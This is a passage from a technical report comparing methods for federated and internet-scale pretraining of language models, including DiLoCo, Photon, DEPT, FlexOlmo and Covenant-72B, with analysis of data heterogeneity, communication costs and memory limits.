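of the silos' average movement. That is 19% in the first round, 69% in the tenth and 89% in the twentieth, while plain averaging covers 100% from the start. The slow start is not the whole explanation, however. It would add a roughly fixed delay, but DiLoCo's delay grew from 5,400 seconds at the first target to 9,500 at the second.

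The silos' own settings may also have contributed to DiLoCo's divergence. They came from a recipe designed for plain averaging, with a high inner learning rate for such small batches, and the search varied only DiLoCo's outer rate. Palanciyan and colleagues ran DiLoCo at an outer rate of 0.7 with similar batches and half the peak inner rate, and their runs did not diverge, though they used a different model and fewer silos. In theory, no outer learning rate can make up for an inner one that is too large. The test shows that plain averaging works better than DiLoCo with Photon's settings, but not that Photon would beat a DiLoCo run with its own tuned settings. Other studies have found that outer momentum helps.

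### Training across three supercomputers

Palanciyan and colleagues instead aimed to make computing time awarded at scattered sites usable at all. A job on a public supercomputer starts when the queue allows and ends when its time limit expires. That limit is at most 24 hours on Frontier, 48 on LUMI's standard queue and 120 on Snellius. A federation therefore has to cope with sites that join late and leave early. The system handles this in three places.

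The server merges updates with elastic aggregation, which works with any number of live sites. It weights each site's update by the number of tokens the site processed. If only one site reports, the server applies its update with an outer learning rate of 1 instead of 0.7, because there is nothing to average. Each update includes the number of the round it started from, and the server rejects updates from old rounds. A site that joins late downloads the current model and continues from the current point in the schedule.

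Data leasing divides the text among sites during training. Every site stores the same tokenised corpus, and a coordinator cuts it into blocks of 1,024 sequences and shuffles their order. Each site leases enough blocks for one round. LUMI's eight devices each processed eight sequences per step, so 100 steps needed 6,400 sequences, or seven blocks after rounding up. A site must keep sending signals to hold its lease, and if it stops, the blocks return to the pool. It saves its model before marking the blocks as done, so a crash cannot leave text marked as used when the training on it was lost.

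In a run of almost 24 hours, the sites borrowed 2,070 blocks and finished 2,045. The other 25 returned to the pool after sites left the run on four occasions, and each time only the lease in progress was lost. Frontier trained on 58% of the finished blocks, LUMI on 32% and Snellius on 10%. With fixed equal shares, Snellius would have left most of its share unread. This arrangement requires every site to hold the same text, so hospitals with private records could not use it.

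Queue-aware placement gives work to whichever supercomputers can start it soonest. A standard command gets an estimated start time from each site's scheduler without putting the job in the queue. These estimates are too late because they assume that every job will use its full time limit, so the planner shortens them using data from past jobs. The savings have been projected for a run of 100 billion tokens with an idealised queue, but not measured. In one projection, Snellius was busy for the first 40 hours, so LUMI began training alone, and the run finished in 2.28 days, 18% sooner than if it had waited for both sites. When LUMI was the busy site, Snellius finished the run alone in 1.58 days, which saved 43%.

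### Where its time went

Each round carried about 110 seconds of overhead for exchanging weights and saving the model, almost regardless of how long the silos trained alone.

| Steps between synchronisations (H) | Computing | Overhead | Overhead as share of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 236 s | 112 s | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1,774 s | 107 s | 5.7% |
| 2,000 | 3,602 s | 116 s | 3.1% |

Palanciyan and colleagues measured this with two clients that both ran on LUMI, so the result does not include the effect of distance between continents. The model's payload is only 1.4 GB, and downloading and uploading it took about 95 seconds, an average of 0.24 Gbit/s. Software is part of the reason the transfer was slow. Flower's standard messages split the model into 310 pieces, and sending a single file over HTTP instead cut the overhead by 8%.

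The two-site run merged every 100 steps and took 19.8 hours, against 5.7 hours for central training on Snellius alone. Its 200 merges would have taken about 6 of the 14 extra hours, so slow communication accounts for less than half of the difference. Most of the rest probably came from LUMI's slower chips, since 200 rounds at the computing time measured there already add up to 13 hours. When both sites processed equal batches, Snellius finished each phase 127 seconds early and was idle for 75% of it. Giving Snellius more text per step brought the two sites' finishing times within 13 seconds of each other.

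The three-site run reached a better perplexity than the two-site run, 34.7 against 37.5, but this does not show that a third site helped. Frontier and LUMI trained together and then dropped out, and Snellius finished the run alone, with no loss from averaging.

### Matching tokens or matching steps

Palanciyan and colleagues attribute the conflict between their results and Photon's to the number of optimiser steps. They say Photon's silos took about eight times as many steps as central training on the same number of tokens, and used higher learning rates. Their own comparison uses the same number of tokens, number of steps and total batch size for federated and central training.

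A token budget does not fix the number of training steps. Central training with batches of 96 sequences takes 20,000 steps to read 3.9 billion tokens, but four silos can read the same text in different numbers of steps.

| Batch per silo | Total batch | Steps per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 48 | 40,000 |
| 24 | 96 | 20,000 |
| 96 | 384 | 5,000 |

In the first row, the federated model gets twice as many updates as the central one and may perform better for that reason alone. In the last row, it gets a quarter as many. Only the middle row isolates the effect of merging rarely, and it doesn't cover the situation most institutions face, because new silos normally enlarge the total batch.

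Sani and colleagues used small batches for two reasons. A silo with few GPUs can process only so much at once, and the noise from small batches tends to push training towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights do little harm and models often do better on new text. Small batches normally require a lower learning rate, and the team's central runs diverged without one. Averaging the silos' updates makes the combined update smaller, which kept federated training stable at a high learning rate.

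One of the study's experiments supports the point about steps. Eight silos trained the 125-million-parameter model to a fixed token budget, with one or four dropping out of every round. The final perplexity tended to improve with more dropouts. With fewer silos per round, the total batch was smaller, so the run needed more rounds to read the same text and took proportionally longer. Training failed only when seven of the eight dropped out.

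However, the eightfold figure fits only Photon's smallest model. For that model, central training used batches of 256 and a learning-rate schedule of 5,120 steps, while each silo used batches of 32 and a schedule of 40,960 steps. With eight silos and a matched token budget, each silo takes only 5,120 steps, and 40,960 is the total across all eight. Both methods have the same peak learning rate, but when training ends, a silo's rate is still about 97% of its peak, while the central rate has fallen to 10%.

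Photon reported its gains at 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. For those runs, it lists the same batch size, peak learning rate and schedule for each silo as for the whole central run. Each silo took about half as many steps as central training, not eight times as many. The criticism that the comparison was uneven is correct, but in the large runs the main mismatch was the amount of training text.

### What could explain the opposite results

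The central baselines in both studies look weak. When Palanciyan and colleagues repeated their central run with a higher peak learning rate, perplexity fell from 28.2 to 24.5. That lowers the loss by 0.14, as much as Photon's advantage over central training at 1.3 billion parameters. Compared with this better baseline, the loss is 0.35 higher in the three-site run and 0.43 higher in the two-site run. Palanciyan and colleagues report no federated run at the higher rate, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than the published one.

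Many other things differed between the studies.

| | Photon, 7 billion parameters | Three supercomputers |
|---|---|---|
| Outer step | plain averaging | Nesterov momentum, outer rate 0.7 |
| Steps between merges | 500 | 100 |
| Batch of one silo | equal to the central batch | part of the central batch |
| Text, relative to central | about twice | the same |
| Chips | the same type at every site | different types |
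| Participation | every silo, every round | sites joined and left |

Some of these are poor explanations on their own. Photon's longer interval should have hurt its result. Its larger model should have helped, but in the tuned comparisons model size changed the gap by hundredths, not tenths. Outer momentum usually improves quality, yet the study without it got the better result. Momentum may, however, have been a poor fit for the settings used on the supercomputers.

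Photon certainly benefited from the extra text, and probably also from its baseline's unfinished schedule. The supercomputer run probably suffered from its small, noisy batches and its short length. Its central model was trained on about 6.5 tokens per parameter, the same as Photon's at 7 billion parameters, and a short run leaves little time to recover from drift. The published results cannot show how much each cause contributed to either gap, because each study changed several things at once and neither reports repeated runs.

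A few extra runs would narrow the list of possible explanations. Photon's comparison lacks a central model trained on all 92 billion tokens with a completed schedule. The supercomputer study lacks a federated run at the higher learning rate and a single-site run that takes an outer step every 100 steps, which would separate the effect of the outer optimiser from that of merging. The supercomputer study's missing runs would take little compute, since central training of the 0.6-billion-parameter model took less than six hours on Snellius.

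## What changes when each institution holds different data?

Photon and the three-supercomputer run both gave their sites random shares of one public corpus, but institutions cannot divide their own records this way. Each institution trains on text from its own work, so its local steps move its replica towards weights that suit that text, and a longer interval between merges moves it further. This pushes each replica in the same direction every round, whereas batch noise pushes it in a new direction each time and partly cancels in the merge.

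In experiments so far, the loss in model quality was modest when silos held different kinds of public text and all took part in every round. However, most of those models were small, and almost no published quality results come from truly private text.

### Why the silos settle in the wrong place

In the two-silo example from the first section, silo A's gradient is *w* − 10 and silo B's is 3*w* + 6. The best value of *w* is therefore 10 for A alone, −2 for B alone, and 1 for the two together.

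Suppose the silos train with a learning rate of 0.1 and merge by plain averaging until the shared parameter stops changing. Its final value depends on the interval between merges.

| Local steps before merging (H) | Shared parameter settles at | Extra loss compared with the best value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 4.00 | 9.0 |

With 100 local steps, each silo reaches its own best value before every merge, and the average of 10 and −2 is 4. More rounds don't help, because from 4 the silos move in opposite directions and the merge returns them to 4. DiLoCo's outer momentum doesn't change this resting point either, since the outer step is zero where the silos' movements cancel. A smaller inner learning rate helps, but each round makes less progress. With 10 local steps, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the resting point from 2.82 to 1.20.

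The error would disappear if the two losses were equally steep, because the average of the silos' best values would then be the joint best value. It would also disappear if one set of weights suited both silos. This second possibility is the main reason for optimism about language models, since a model with billions of parameters may be able to fit both medical notes and physics papers. In their first paper on federated pretraining, Sani and colleagues argued that differences in data matter much less for large language models than for the small models used in earlier federated research.

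When silos hold different data, the weight given to each silo also affects which model training aims for. In the example, giving A three-quarters of the weight in the objective moves the joint best value from 1 to 4. If silos held random shares of the data, training would aim for the same model under any weighting.

### What the theory predicts

A short calculation shows how the cost grows with the interval. Suppose that, at any weights, a silo's gradient differs from the average gradient of all silos by at most ζ. After H steps at learning rate η, the silo can be about ηHζ away from the path of central training. If L is the steepest curvature of the loss, that distance adds a loss of roughly L(ηHζ)². A run that starts at distance D from the best weights and takes T steps also has some loss left because it has not finished, roughly D²/(ηT). The total is

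D²/(ηT) + L(ηHζ)²

A higher learning rate shrinks the first part and raises the second. At the best compromise, both are proportional to

(L ζ² D⁴)^(1/3) × (H/T)^(2/3)

In *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020) proved a worst-case bound that includes a drift term for differences between the silos' data. When the data are identically distributed, drift comes from noise, and its term grows only with the cube root of the interval H. This is because noise moves a silo's model like a random walk, over a distance proportional to √H instead of H. Making H eight times as long doubles the noise term but quadruples the term from different data. The number of silos does not appear in the term from different data, so adding silos does not reduce it.

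The proof assumes losses with a single valley, plain gradient steps, plain averaging, and a limit ζ on the gap between silos' gradients that holds for every setting of the weights. Training a language model with DiLoCo meets none of the first three assumptions. Even the two-silo example violates the fourth, because the gap between the gradients of A and B keeps growing as *w* grows. The theory predicts the direction of the effect well but its size poorly.

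One remedy is SCAFFOLD, a federated method from 2020 in which each silo estimates how its gradient differs from the average and subtracts that difference at every local step. At *w* = 1, A's gradient is −9 and B's is 9, while the average is 0. A therefore adds 9 to its gradients and B subtracts 9. Both corrected gradients are then zero at *w* = 1, so the silos stay there whatever the interval between synchronizations. Sending the corrections can double the payload, to 28 GB in the four-silo example. The corrections are also exact only for plain gradient steps, not for AdamW, which rescales every gradient.

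### Experiments that split text by source or language

In one version of the original DiLoCo experiments, each replica trained on its own cluster of similar web pages. This version learned more slowly at first than the one with randomly split data, but it ended at about the same quality.

Sani and colleagues tested Photon with larger differences between clients' data. They took scientific preprints, web pages, Wikipedia and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg from The Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text. They gave each client one source in a federation of four, and divided the sources further for federations of 8 and 16. For comparison, they ran the same federations on randomly mixed text.

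When every client took part in every round, perplexity fell much as it did with random shares. Adding clients still shortened training, but by less than with random shares, which the team attributes to conflicting gradients. When the team sampled only 25% or 50% of the 16 clients per round, perplexity swung more from round to round, and training was slower and ended worse than with all 16. This fits the example above, since a round without the preprint clients pulls the model towards books and web pages.

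The published results are curves, so the size of the penalty is hard to state. The team also measured perplexity only on C4's web pages, so a model that had learned little from the preprints or the books could still have scored well.

Smaller experiments show that settings tuned on randomly divided data may not work when each worker holds different data. *HALoS* (2025), which presents a method for asynchronous training over slow networks, includes a test in which 16 workers trained a tiny model to predict the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Each worker held the lines of a different speaking part. A competing asynchronous method had to communicate every 16 steps instead of every 32 to avoid diverging. Applying momentum to the shared model (outer momentum) lowered HALoS's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, which the paper attributes to momentum accumulating conflicting directions. DiLoCo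 could have the same problem, since its advantage over plain averaging comes from outer momentum.

In *Task Vector Descent* (2026), Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues studied a related problem with one model instead of several. They trained each model on one domain after another and varied how long it trained on each before switching, while keeping the text the same. Longer periods made the model better on the current domain and worse on the others. Keeping only a fraction of the weight change from each period often gave better average performance across domains, and it beat lowering the learning rate by the same factor. The federated equivalent is an outer learning rate below 1, though this study did not merge replicas.

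### When the slow silo has the unusual data

Differences in data do more harm when workers also differ in speed. Al Asif and colleagues trained a model of only 15 million parameters on five workers of unequal speed. The loss was 7.91 when each worker had its own language and 7.35 when they shared mixed text, so separating the languages raised perplexity by 75%.

In a further test with one language per worker, one worker took 1 second per step and the other four took 15. On the same amount of text, synchronous training, which waits for every worker, reached 6.62 (lower is better). Asynchronous training with the team's correction reached only 7.64 because the fast worker's language dominated the updates. When all workers ran at the same speed, the corrected method reached 6.50, slightly better than synchronous training.

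Li, Li, Chard and colleagues found a similar result with a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, in *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers* (2026). They fine-tuned it on four American supercomputers, each with different chemistry tasks. Aurora, for instance, had chemical reactions, and Perlmutter had conversions between ways of naming molecules. In a small run that used the sites' ordinary job queues, each site did 10 of the 40 training rounds under plain FedAvg, while Frontier did 14 and Aurora 6 under an asynchronous method that merged each update on arrival. After the same 17,000 seconds, FedAvg had the lower loss on all tasks, about 0.46 compared with 0.54, even though it waited for every site.

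How far each copy drifted depended on its subject. In a larger run with 64 nodes per site, the researchers tested each site's copy on all 14 tasks just before merging. Perlmutter's copy did best, probably because naming molecules draws on knowledge that all the tasks need. Polaris's copy, which had the smallest dataset, spread over six kinds of property prediction, did worst. The merged model beat all four copies in every round, and its loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight rounds. Li and colleagues warn that more local training increases the drift, and they name SCAFFOLD's corrections as a possible remedy.

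### Letting each silo keep its own vocabulary

Silos with different text also use different words. A language model stores a vector for every token in an embedding table, and a silo that trains on Swahili has little to contribute to the vectors for Chinese. Iacob, Sani and colleagues (2024), in *DEPT*, separated this table from the rest of the model, which they call the transformer body. The silos take 500 local AdamW steps and then average the body. They handle the table in one of three ways:

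- **GLOB** averages the whole table, as ordinary federated training does.
- **TRIM** sends each silo only the vectors for tokens in its own text and averages each vector over the silos that use it.
- **SPEC** never exchanges the table. Each silo can even use its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens.

The payload savings are large for multilingual models because their embedding tables are very large. In one model, the table held 192 million of the 278 million parameters, so SPEC cut the payload to less than a third of its original size. TRIM saves less and weakens privacy, because it reveals to the server which tokens occur in each silo's text.

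A SPEC model has no shared embedding table after training, so it needs a further phase of training with a new one. Iacob and colleagues trained every method, including central training, for another 15 to 19% of steps in this phase. They used 16 Pile sources as silos in one test and eight languages in another. The next table gives average perplexity for models of about 350 million parameters on the 16 sources and one unseen source.

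| Method | Extra phase starts with a new random table | Extra phase keeps the trained table |
|---|---|---|
| Central training, best variant | 36.9 | 22.3 |
| GLOB | 31.6 | 21.1 |
| TRIM | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| SPEC | 32.7 | not possible |
| SPEC, own tokenisers | 31.2 | not possible |

The claim that DEPT improves perplexity by about 15% is based on the first column. That column compares the transformer bodies fairly, but it discards the embedding table that central training had learned. When central training keeps its table, GLOB, the variant with no separate embeddings, leads by about 5%. The results therefore support averaging more than separate embeddings. Having no shared vocabulary also raised perplexity. The best SPEC model had a perplexity of 31.2, which is 48% higher than the 21.1 for GLOB with its trained table.

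With trained tables, GLOB's perplexity averaged 32.4 over the eight languages, against 34.6 for the best central model. GLOB did better on Urdu (15.5 against 20.6) but worse on Italian (39.6 against 25.2 for the central variant that did best there). These differences are partly due to how often each method sampled each language.

The tests ran the extra phase centrally, on the same mixture of sources that had represented the silos. Real silos with private data could not pool their text this way and would need public text that resembles their own.

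### Combining experts instead of averaging weights

An institution can also train alone and share the result once. The simplest way to combine the finished models is to average them, which amounts to FedAvg with a single merge at the end. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues tested this as a baseline in *FlexOlmo* (2025). They started from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public text, then trained separate copies on mathematics, computer code and educational text, for 50 billion tokens each. Averaging after so much separate training destroyed most of what the copies had learned. The mathematics copy scored 50.4 on mathematics tests, while the average of all the models scored 17.5. On code, the code copy scored 22.4 and the average scored 8.2.

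FlexOlmo keeps the specialists apart inside one mixture-of-experts model:

1. Everyone receives the same public model. Its attention layers, which move information between tokens, stay frozen from then on.
2. Each data owner copies the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and trains only that copy on its own text. The frozen public blocks run alongside it, so the new expert learns to work with them.
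3. The owner also trains a short vector that describes its text. For each token, a router compares these vectors with the token's current representation and picks the best-matching experts.
4. To combine the experts, someone places the blocks side by side and stacks the vectors. This takes no joint training, though a brief tuning of the router on similar public text helps.

Without training alongside the frozen public blocks, the average score on 24 tests fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The final model combined a public expert with seven others. It has 37 billion parameters, about 20 billion of which are active for each token. By the same arithmetic, one expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, or 8.6 GB. An owner with a 2.5 Gbit/s connection would upload it once, in about half a minute.

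Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model on the pooled text of the three-specialist test. With the same training compute as FlexOlmo, enough for only half the text, it averaged 46.3 against FlexOlmo's 47.8. With twice the compute and all the text, it reached 51.5. The 3.7-point gap between that score and FlexOlmo's is one estimate of the performance lost by keeping the data apart.

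The full eight-expert model averaged 52.4 over 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Results on the owners' own subjects were less even.

| Tests | Public model | Owner's model alone | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 53.1 | 48.5 |
| Code | 1.1 | 21.0 | 17.2 |
| Poetry | 47.8 | 67.5 | 62.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 77.7 | 80.7 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 52.0 | 54.3 |

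An owner who cares only about mathematics, code or poetry would do better with its own specialist model. The combined model suits owners who want breadth, since every specialist model did worse than the public model on average.

FlexOlmo needs only one exchange, but this has drawbacks. Somebody must first pretrain a strong public model centrally, and the private text can change only the experts, not the attention layers. Answering also takes more computation: a version with three active experts needed 2.5 times as much per answer as a plain 7-billion-parameter model. However, a data owner can withdraw later by deleting its expert. Removing the news expert made news writing worse and hardly changed performance on unrelated tasks.

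The models can also leak some of their training text. The team prompted them with the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and counted how many continuations nearly reproduced the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, 1.6% for the mathematics copy alone and 0.7% for FlexOlmo. The team recommends formal privacy protection during training if the text is sensitive. All seven "closed" collections were public or formerly public text that stood in for private data.

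### The comparison an institution needs

Comparing the federated model with one trained only on an institution's own data is more useful to that institution than comparing it with a central model. Institutions often ask for the second comparison, although they cannot legally train a central model. In the two-silo example, even a perfect central model ends at 1, where A's loss is 40.5, while A could reach zero by training alone. A real institution has too little text to do so well alone and gains from the others' data, but the size of that gain has to be measured.

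A fair comparison between federated training and an institution training alone gives the lone institution the same public starting model and the same number of steps, and tests both models on its own text and on everyone's. No law prevents this comparison, since each silo uses only its own data. The gap between federated and central training is still worth knowing because it shows how much a better merging method could recover. Institutions have to estimate this gap on public text that differs between sites about as much as their own does.

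| Study | How the data differed | What the federated model was compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sani and colleagues, Photon | four text sources | the same federation on randomly mixed text |
| Iacob and colleagues, DEPT | 16 sources or eight languages | central training |
| Al Asif and colleagues | five languages | mixed text and other merging rules |
| Li and colleagues | chemistry tasks | each site's copy just before merging |
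| Shi and colleagues | seven subject areas | the public model, each owner alone, and pooled training |

The row for Li and colleagues compares the merged model with local models that had each started the round from the shared model and then trained for one round on one speciality. The comparison therefore measures drift within a round. It does not show how well a laboratory would have done by training alone from the beginning, or which model is better at that laboratory's own tasks. The result is easy to misread, and Kotevska and colleagues cite it as evidence that the federation outperformed every facility's local model.

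*Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes adapters fine-tuned across two or three collections of clinical text. The federated models beat those fine-tuned at a single site, including on collections from outside the federation, but central training did best. Adapters change a pretrained model only a little, so these results are weak evidence about drift in pretraining.

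### How much evidence comes from private data

Despite its title, *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) created the differences between sites with a Dirichlet split, which draws each site's mixture of categories at random. Xiong and colleagues set out to study federated pretraining of models that handle images and text, but they froze both the image encoder and the language model and trained only the part that connects them.

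The three weapons laboratories are the clearest exception. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) report that Sandia's first set of real data has about 150 million tokens, 0.3% of what each FlexOlmo owner used. The laboratories' other dataset, about 2 billion tokens of evenly split preprints, was meant for comparing federated with central training.

Kotevska and colleagues do not report how good the model trained on the proprietary data is, and nobody outside the laboratories can repeat that part of the work.

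## How large a model can be trained this way?

The three weapons laboratories trained models with up to 70 billion parameters, but started from weights Meta had already trained. Pretraining a model of that size from scratch takes far more computing. In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues reported the largest pretraining run over the internet yet, which produced the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B. Its test scores are close to those of older, centrally trained models of similar size. For most institutions, memory is the tighter limit, because the standard methods require every silo to hold the whole model. Models trained this way trail those of the leading companies mainly because they are trained on fewer chips.

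### Two runs over the internet

In 2024 Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 sites that it had approved. The sites used DiLoCo and sent every outer gradient in 8-bit numbers. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training of Covenant-72B, which used SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the largest entries of each outer gradient. The table compares the two runs. The scores are unweighted averages over the seven multiple-choice tests in the next section.

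| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion |
| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Sites | up to 14 | up to 20 per round, 16.9 on average |
| GPUs per site | 8 Nvidia H100 | at least 8 Nvidia B200 |
| Link speed per site | about 0.3 Gbit/s, implied by the timings | 0.5 Gbit/s down and 0.11 Gbit/s up, as stated |
| Steps between synchronisations (H) | 100 | 30 |
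| Values sent | all, in 8 bits | 1.6%, in 2 bits, plus positions |
| Payload | 10 GB | 2 GB |
| Computing per round | 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Synchronisation | 8.3 minutes | 70 seconds |
| Compute utilisation | 82% | 94.5% |
| Average test score | 57.7% | 69.6% |
| Central model for comparison | 61.3% (Llama 2, 7 billion) | 69.3% (K2, 65 billion) |

Covenant-72B had seven times as many parameters but one-fifth the payload. For every chunk of 4,096 entries, a silo sent 64 values of 2 bits, each with a 12-bit position, for a total of 896 bits. The full chunk takes 131,072 bits at 32 bits per entry, which gives the reported compression of 146 times. Relative to the 16-bit numbers used elsewhere in this report, the compression is 73 times.

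The 70-second synchronisation is too short for the stated link speeds. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mbit/s takes 2.4 minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other sites at 500 Mbit/s takes another 10 minutes, which would put utilisation at about 62%. Links eight times faster would give a time close to the one reported, so the limits were probably in megabytes per second, not megabits. A group planning a similar run should allow for about 4 Gbit/s down and 0.9 Gbit/s up at each site. At the reported pace, with the average number of contributors, the whole run would take about 80 days.

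### Updates from strangers

Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their compressed outer gradients to cloud storage, where the validator program examined them. The validator ran quick checks on everyone, such as whether a participant's model was still in sync with the shared one. Each round, it also checked whether updates lowered the loss, but only for some participants, and it used the results to update a running rating so that one lucky or unlucky batch would not decide who took part.

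About 24 participants were active at a time, and the validator chose at most 20 per round, leaving substitutes for any that dropped out. Before averaging, the system rescaled updates relative to their median length so that a single huge update could not dominate. Institutions that know one another have less need for the rating, but the loss check and the rescaling would also catch a corrupted update from a broken machine. Both require someone to see each silo's update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent.

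Open participation also disrupted the training plan. Fewer participants joined than expected, so the organisers held the inner learning rate constant for 13,500 steps to give the run time to reach its token budget. After about 110,000 steps the loss stopped improving, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. Earlier DiLoCo studies, which trained much smaller models, had found no reason to lower that rate during a run.

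### How good the largest models are

The next table compares Covenant-72B with K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's largest Llama 2 model. Scores are percentage accuracy with no example questions in the prompt.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
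| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did better on the tests of school and university knowledge and worse on most others. By a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, K2 used 15% more training compute than Covenant-72B and Llama 2 used 77% more, so Covenant-72B did well for the compute it used.

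The three models were trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't show that merging over the internet preserved quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B trained mostly on DCLM, a web collection published in 2024, and finished on 14 billion tokens of selected material, more than a quarter of it instruction examples. Better text could hide a loss of quality from merging. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled and attribute the differences mainly to data and training recipes. A controlled comparison would need a model of the same size trained centrally on the same text, which would cost as much as the original run. The nearest controlled evidence is SparseLoCo's test with 2 billion parameters and 16 replicas, where perplexity was about 2% worse than with data-parallel training.

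A larger model trained this way is not necessarily better. The Psyche network trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, over the internet on 1.2 trillion tokens, exchanging compressed updates at every step. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, and its average score of 49.0% was well below that of INTELLECT-1, which has a quarter of the parameters.

Covenant-72B's fine-tuning results are also evidence against the claim from the nanochat experiments that local steps damage a model so badly that fine-tuning cannot repair it. After fine-tuning on 14.8 billion tokens, mostly of conversations and worked examples, the model scored 67.4% on MMLU, against 67.9% for K2's chat version. It followed formatting instructions much better than K2 (64.7% against 45.5%) and did worse on maths word problems (63.9% against 79.0%). These are the scores of an ordinary chat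 model, whereas nanochat collapsed to guessing.

### The weakest silo sets the limit

Every silo in these internet runs trains a full replica, which takes much more memory than storing the finished model. In *FoMoE*, Sani and colleagues count about 18 bytes per parameter for AdamW with 16-bit computation: 2 for the working weights, 4 for a higher-precision copy of the weights, 4 for the gradient and 8 for the two running averages. Activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next, also take memory.

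The 7-billion-parameter model in the four-silo example therefore needs at least 126 GB of GPU memory at each silo. If three of the silos have 640 GB and the fourth has 160 GB, the three could each train a model with about 35 billion parameters, but the fourth could hold fewer than 9 billion. The group would have to train a model small enough for the fourth silo or leave that silo out. Faster links or stronger compression would not raise the fourth silo's limit.

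At 72 billion parameters, the same count gives 1.3 TB, nearly all the memory of eight B200 GPUs. SparseLoCo's error-feedback buffer, with one more 32-bit number per parameter, would add 0.3 TB, too much to fit. Covenant-72B's software therefore kept either the buffer or AdamW's averages on the GPUs, but not both at once. It moved the buffer off during training steps and the averages off while the silo prepared its update.

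By giving each silo only part of the model, a group can train a model too large for its weakest member to hold. Researchers have tried dividing mixture-of-experts models by expert and ordinary models into blocks of consecutive layers.

### Spreading experts across silos

Because each token uses only a few experts, Sani and colleagues let each silo hold a subset of them. Every silo also keeps the attention layers, the embeddings and any experts that all tokens share. The number of silos that hold a given expert is called the overlap. After a round of local steps, all silos average the common parts as usual, and the holders of each expert average it among themselves.

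In their designs, experts make up about 20% of a model with 150 million parameters and more than 60% of one with 26 billion. The next table applies the method to the larger model, assuming a 60% expert share, four silos, 16-bit values and 2.5 Gbit/s connections.

| Silos holding each expert | Parameters per silo | Training memory | Each silo sends | Time per synchronisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
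| 4 (full replicas) | 26 billion | 468 GB | 78 GB | 250 s |
| 2 | 18.2 billion | 328 GB | 47 GB | 150 s |
| 1 | 14.3 billion | 257 GB | 31 GB | 100 s |

Even when no two silos hold the same expert, each still holds 55% of the model. Four silos could therefore train a model 1.8 times as large as before. With the same proportion of experts, adding more silos would keep this factor below 2.5.

The best expert for a token may be in another silo, and fetching its result would be far too slow. In the basic version, the router picks the best of the local experts. In a second version, the router can choose any expert in the model, and the token skips the ones its silo doesn't have. Skipping also reduces computation, and it made a 150-million-parameter model train up to 1.4 times as fast on eight B200 GPUs.

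Traffic was up to 45 times lower than with data-parallel training. Most of the reduction apparently comes from merging every 32 steps, and dividing up the experts adds only a factor of 1.42 (32 × 1.42 ≈ 45).

For the same amount of text, perplexity rose as the overlap shrank, because each silo trained with fewer experts. The best compromise was an overlap of about four. If that were also best in a federation of four, every silo would hold a full replica and there would be no saving, so the method looks better suited to groups of eight or more.

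Quality was also tested mainly on a small model, with 54 million parameters. The results for 13 and 100 billion parameters are calculations of traffic, memory and time, not training runs. The silos all had the same hardware and random shares of one corpus. Under those conditions, leaving each expert in place worked best. Moving experts between silos at random added traffic and discarded their AdamW averages. If the silos had different data, an expert that never moved would learn only from the text at the silos holding it. Sani and colleagues suggest that moving experts might then be worthwhile, but they did not test it.

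### Splitting one replica between small sites

The other approach, which also works for models without experts, is for several small sites to act together as one silo, each holding a few consecutive layers, as in pipeline parallelism inside a data centre. If four sites shared a 72-billion-parameter replica equally, each could hold about 324 GB instead of the full 1.3 TB.

The sites then have to communicate at every step, passing activations forward and gradients back. Suppose a model passes 4,096 numbers per token from layer to layer, and a step processes 65,536 tokens. At 16 bits per number, each boundary between sites carries 0.54 GB in each direction. Over 500 steps the total is 537 GB, compared with 21 GB for one uncompressed merge of the 7-billion-parameter model among four silos. Communication is smaller relative to computing in larger models, since doubling the width of the layers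 doubles the activations but roughly quadruples the computing.

The activations therefore need compression too. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) adapts an existing method that chooses a small number of fixed random directions and sends only the part of each activation that lies along them. Using 512 directions instead of 4,096 cuts the traffic by 87.5%, so each transfer in the example takes 0.2 seconds instead of 1.7 at 2.5 Gbit/s. The sending site leaves out one component of the token's embedding, which does not compress well, and the receiving site adds it back from its own copy.

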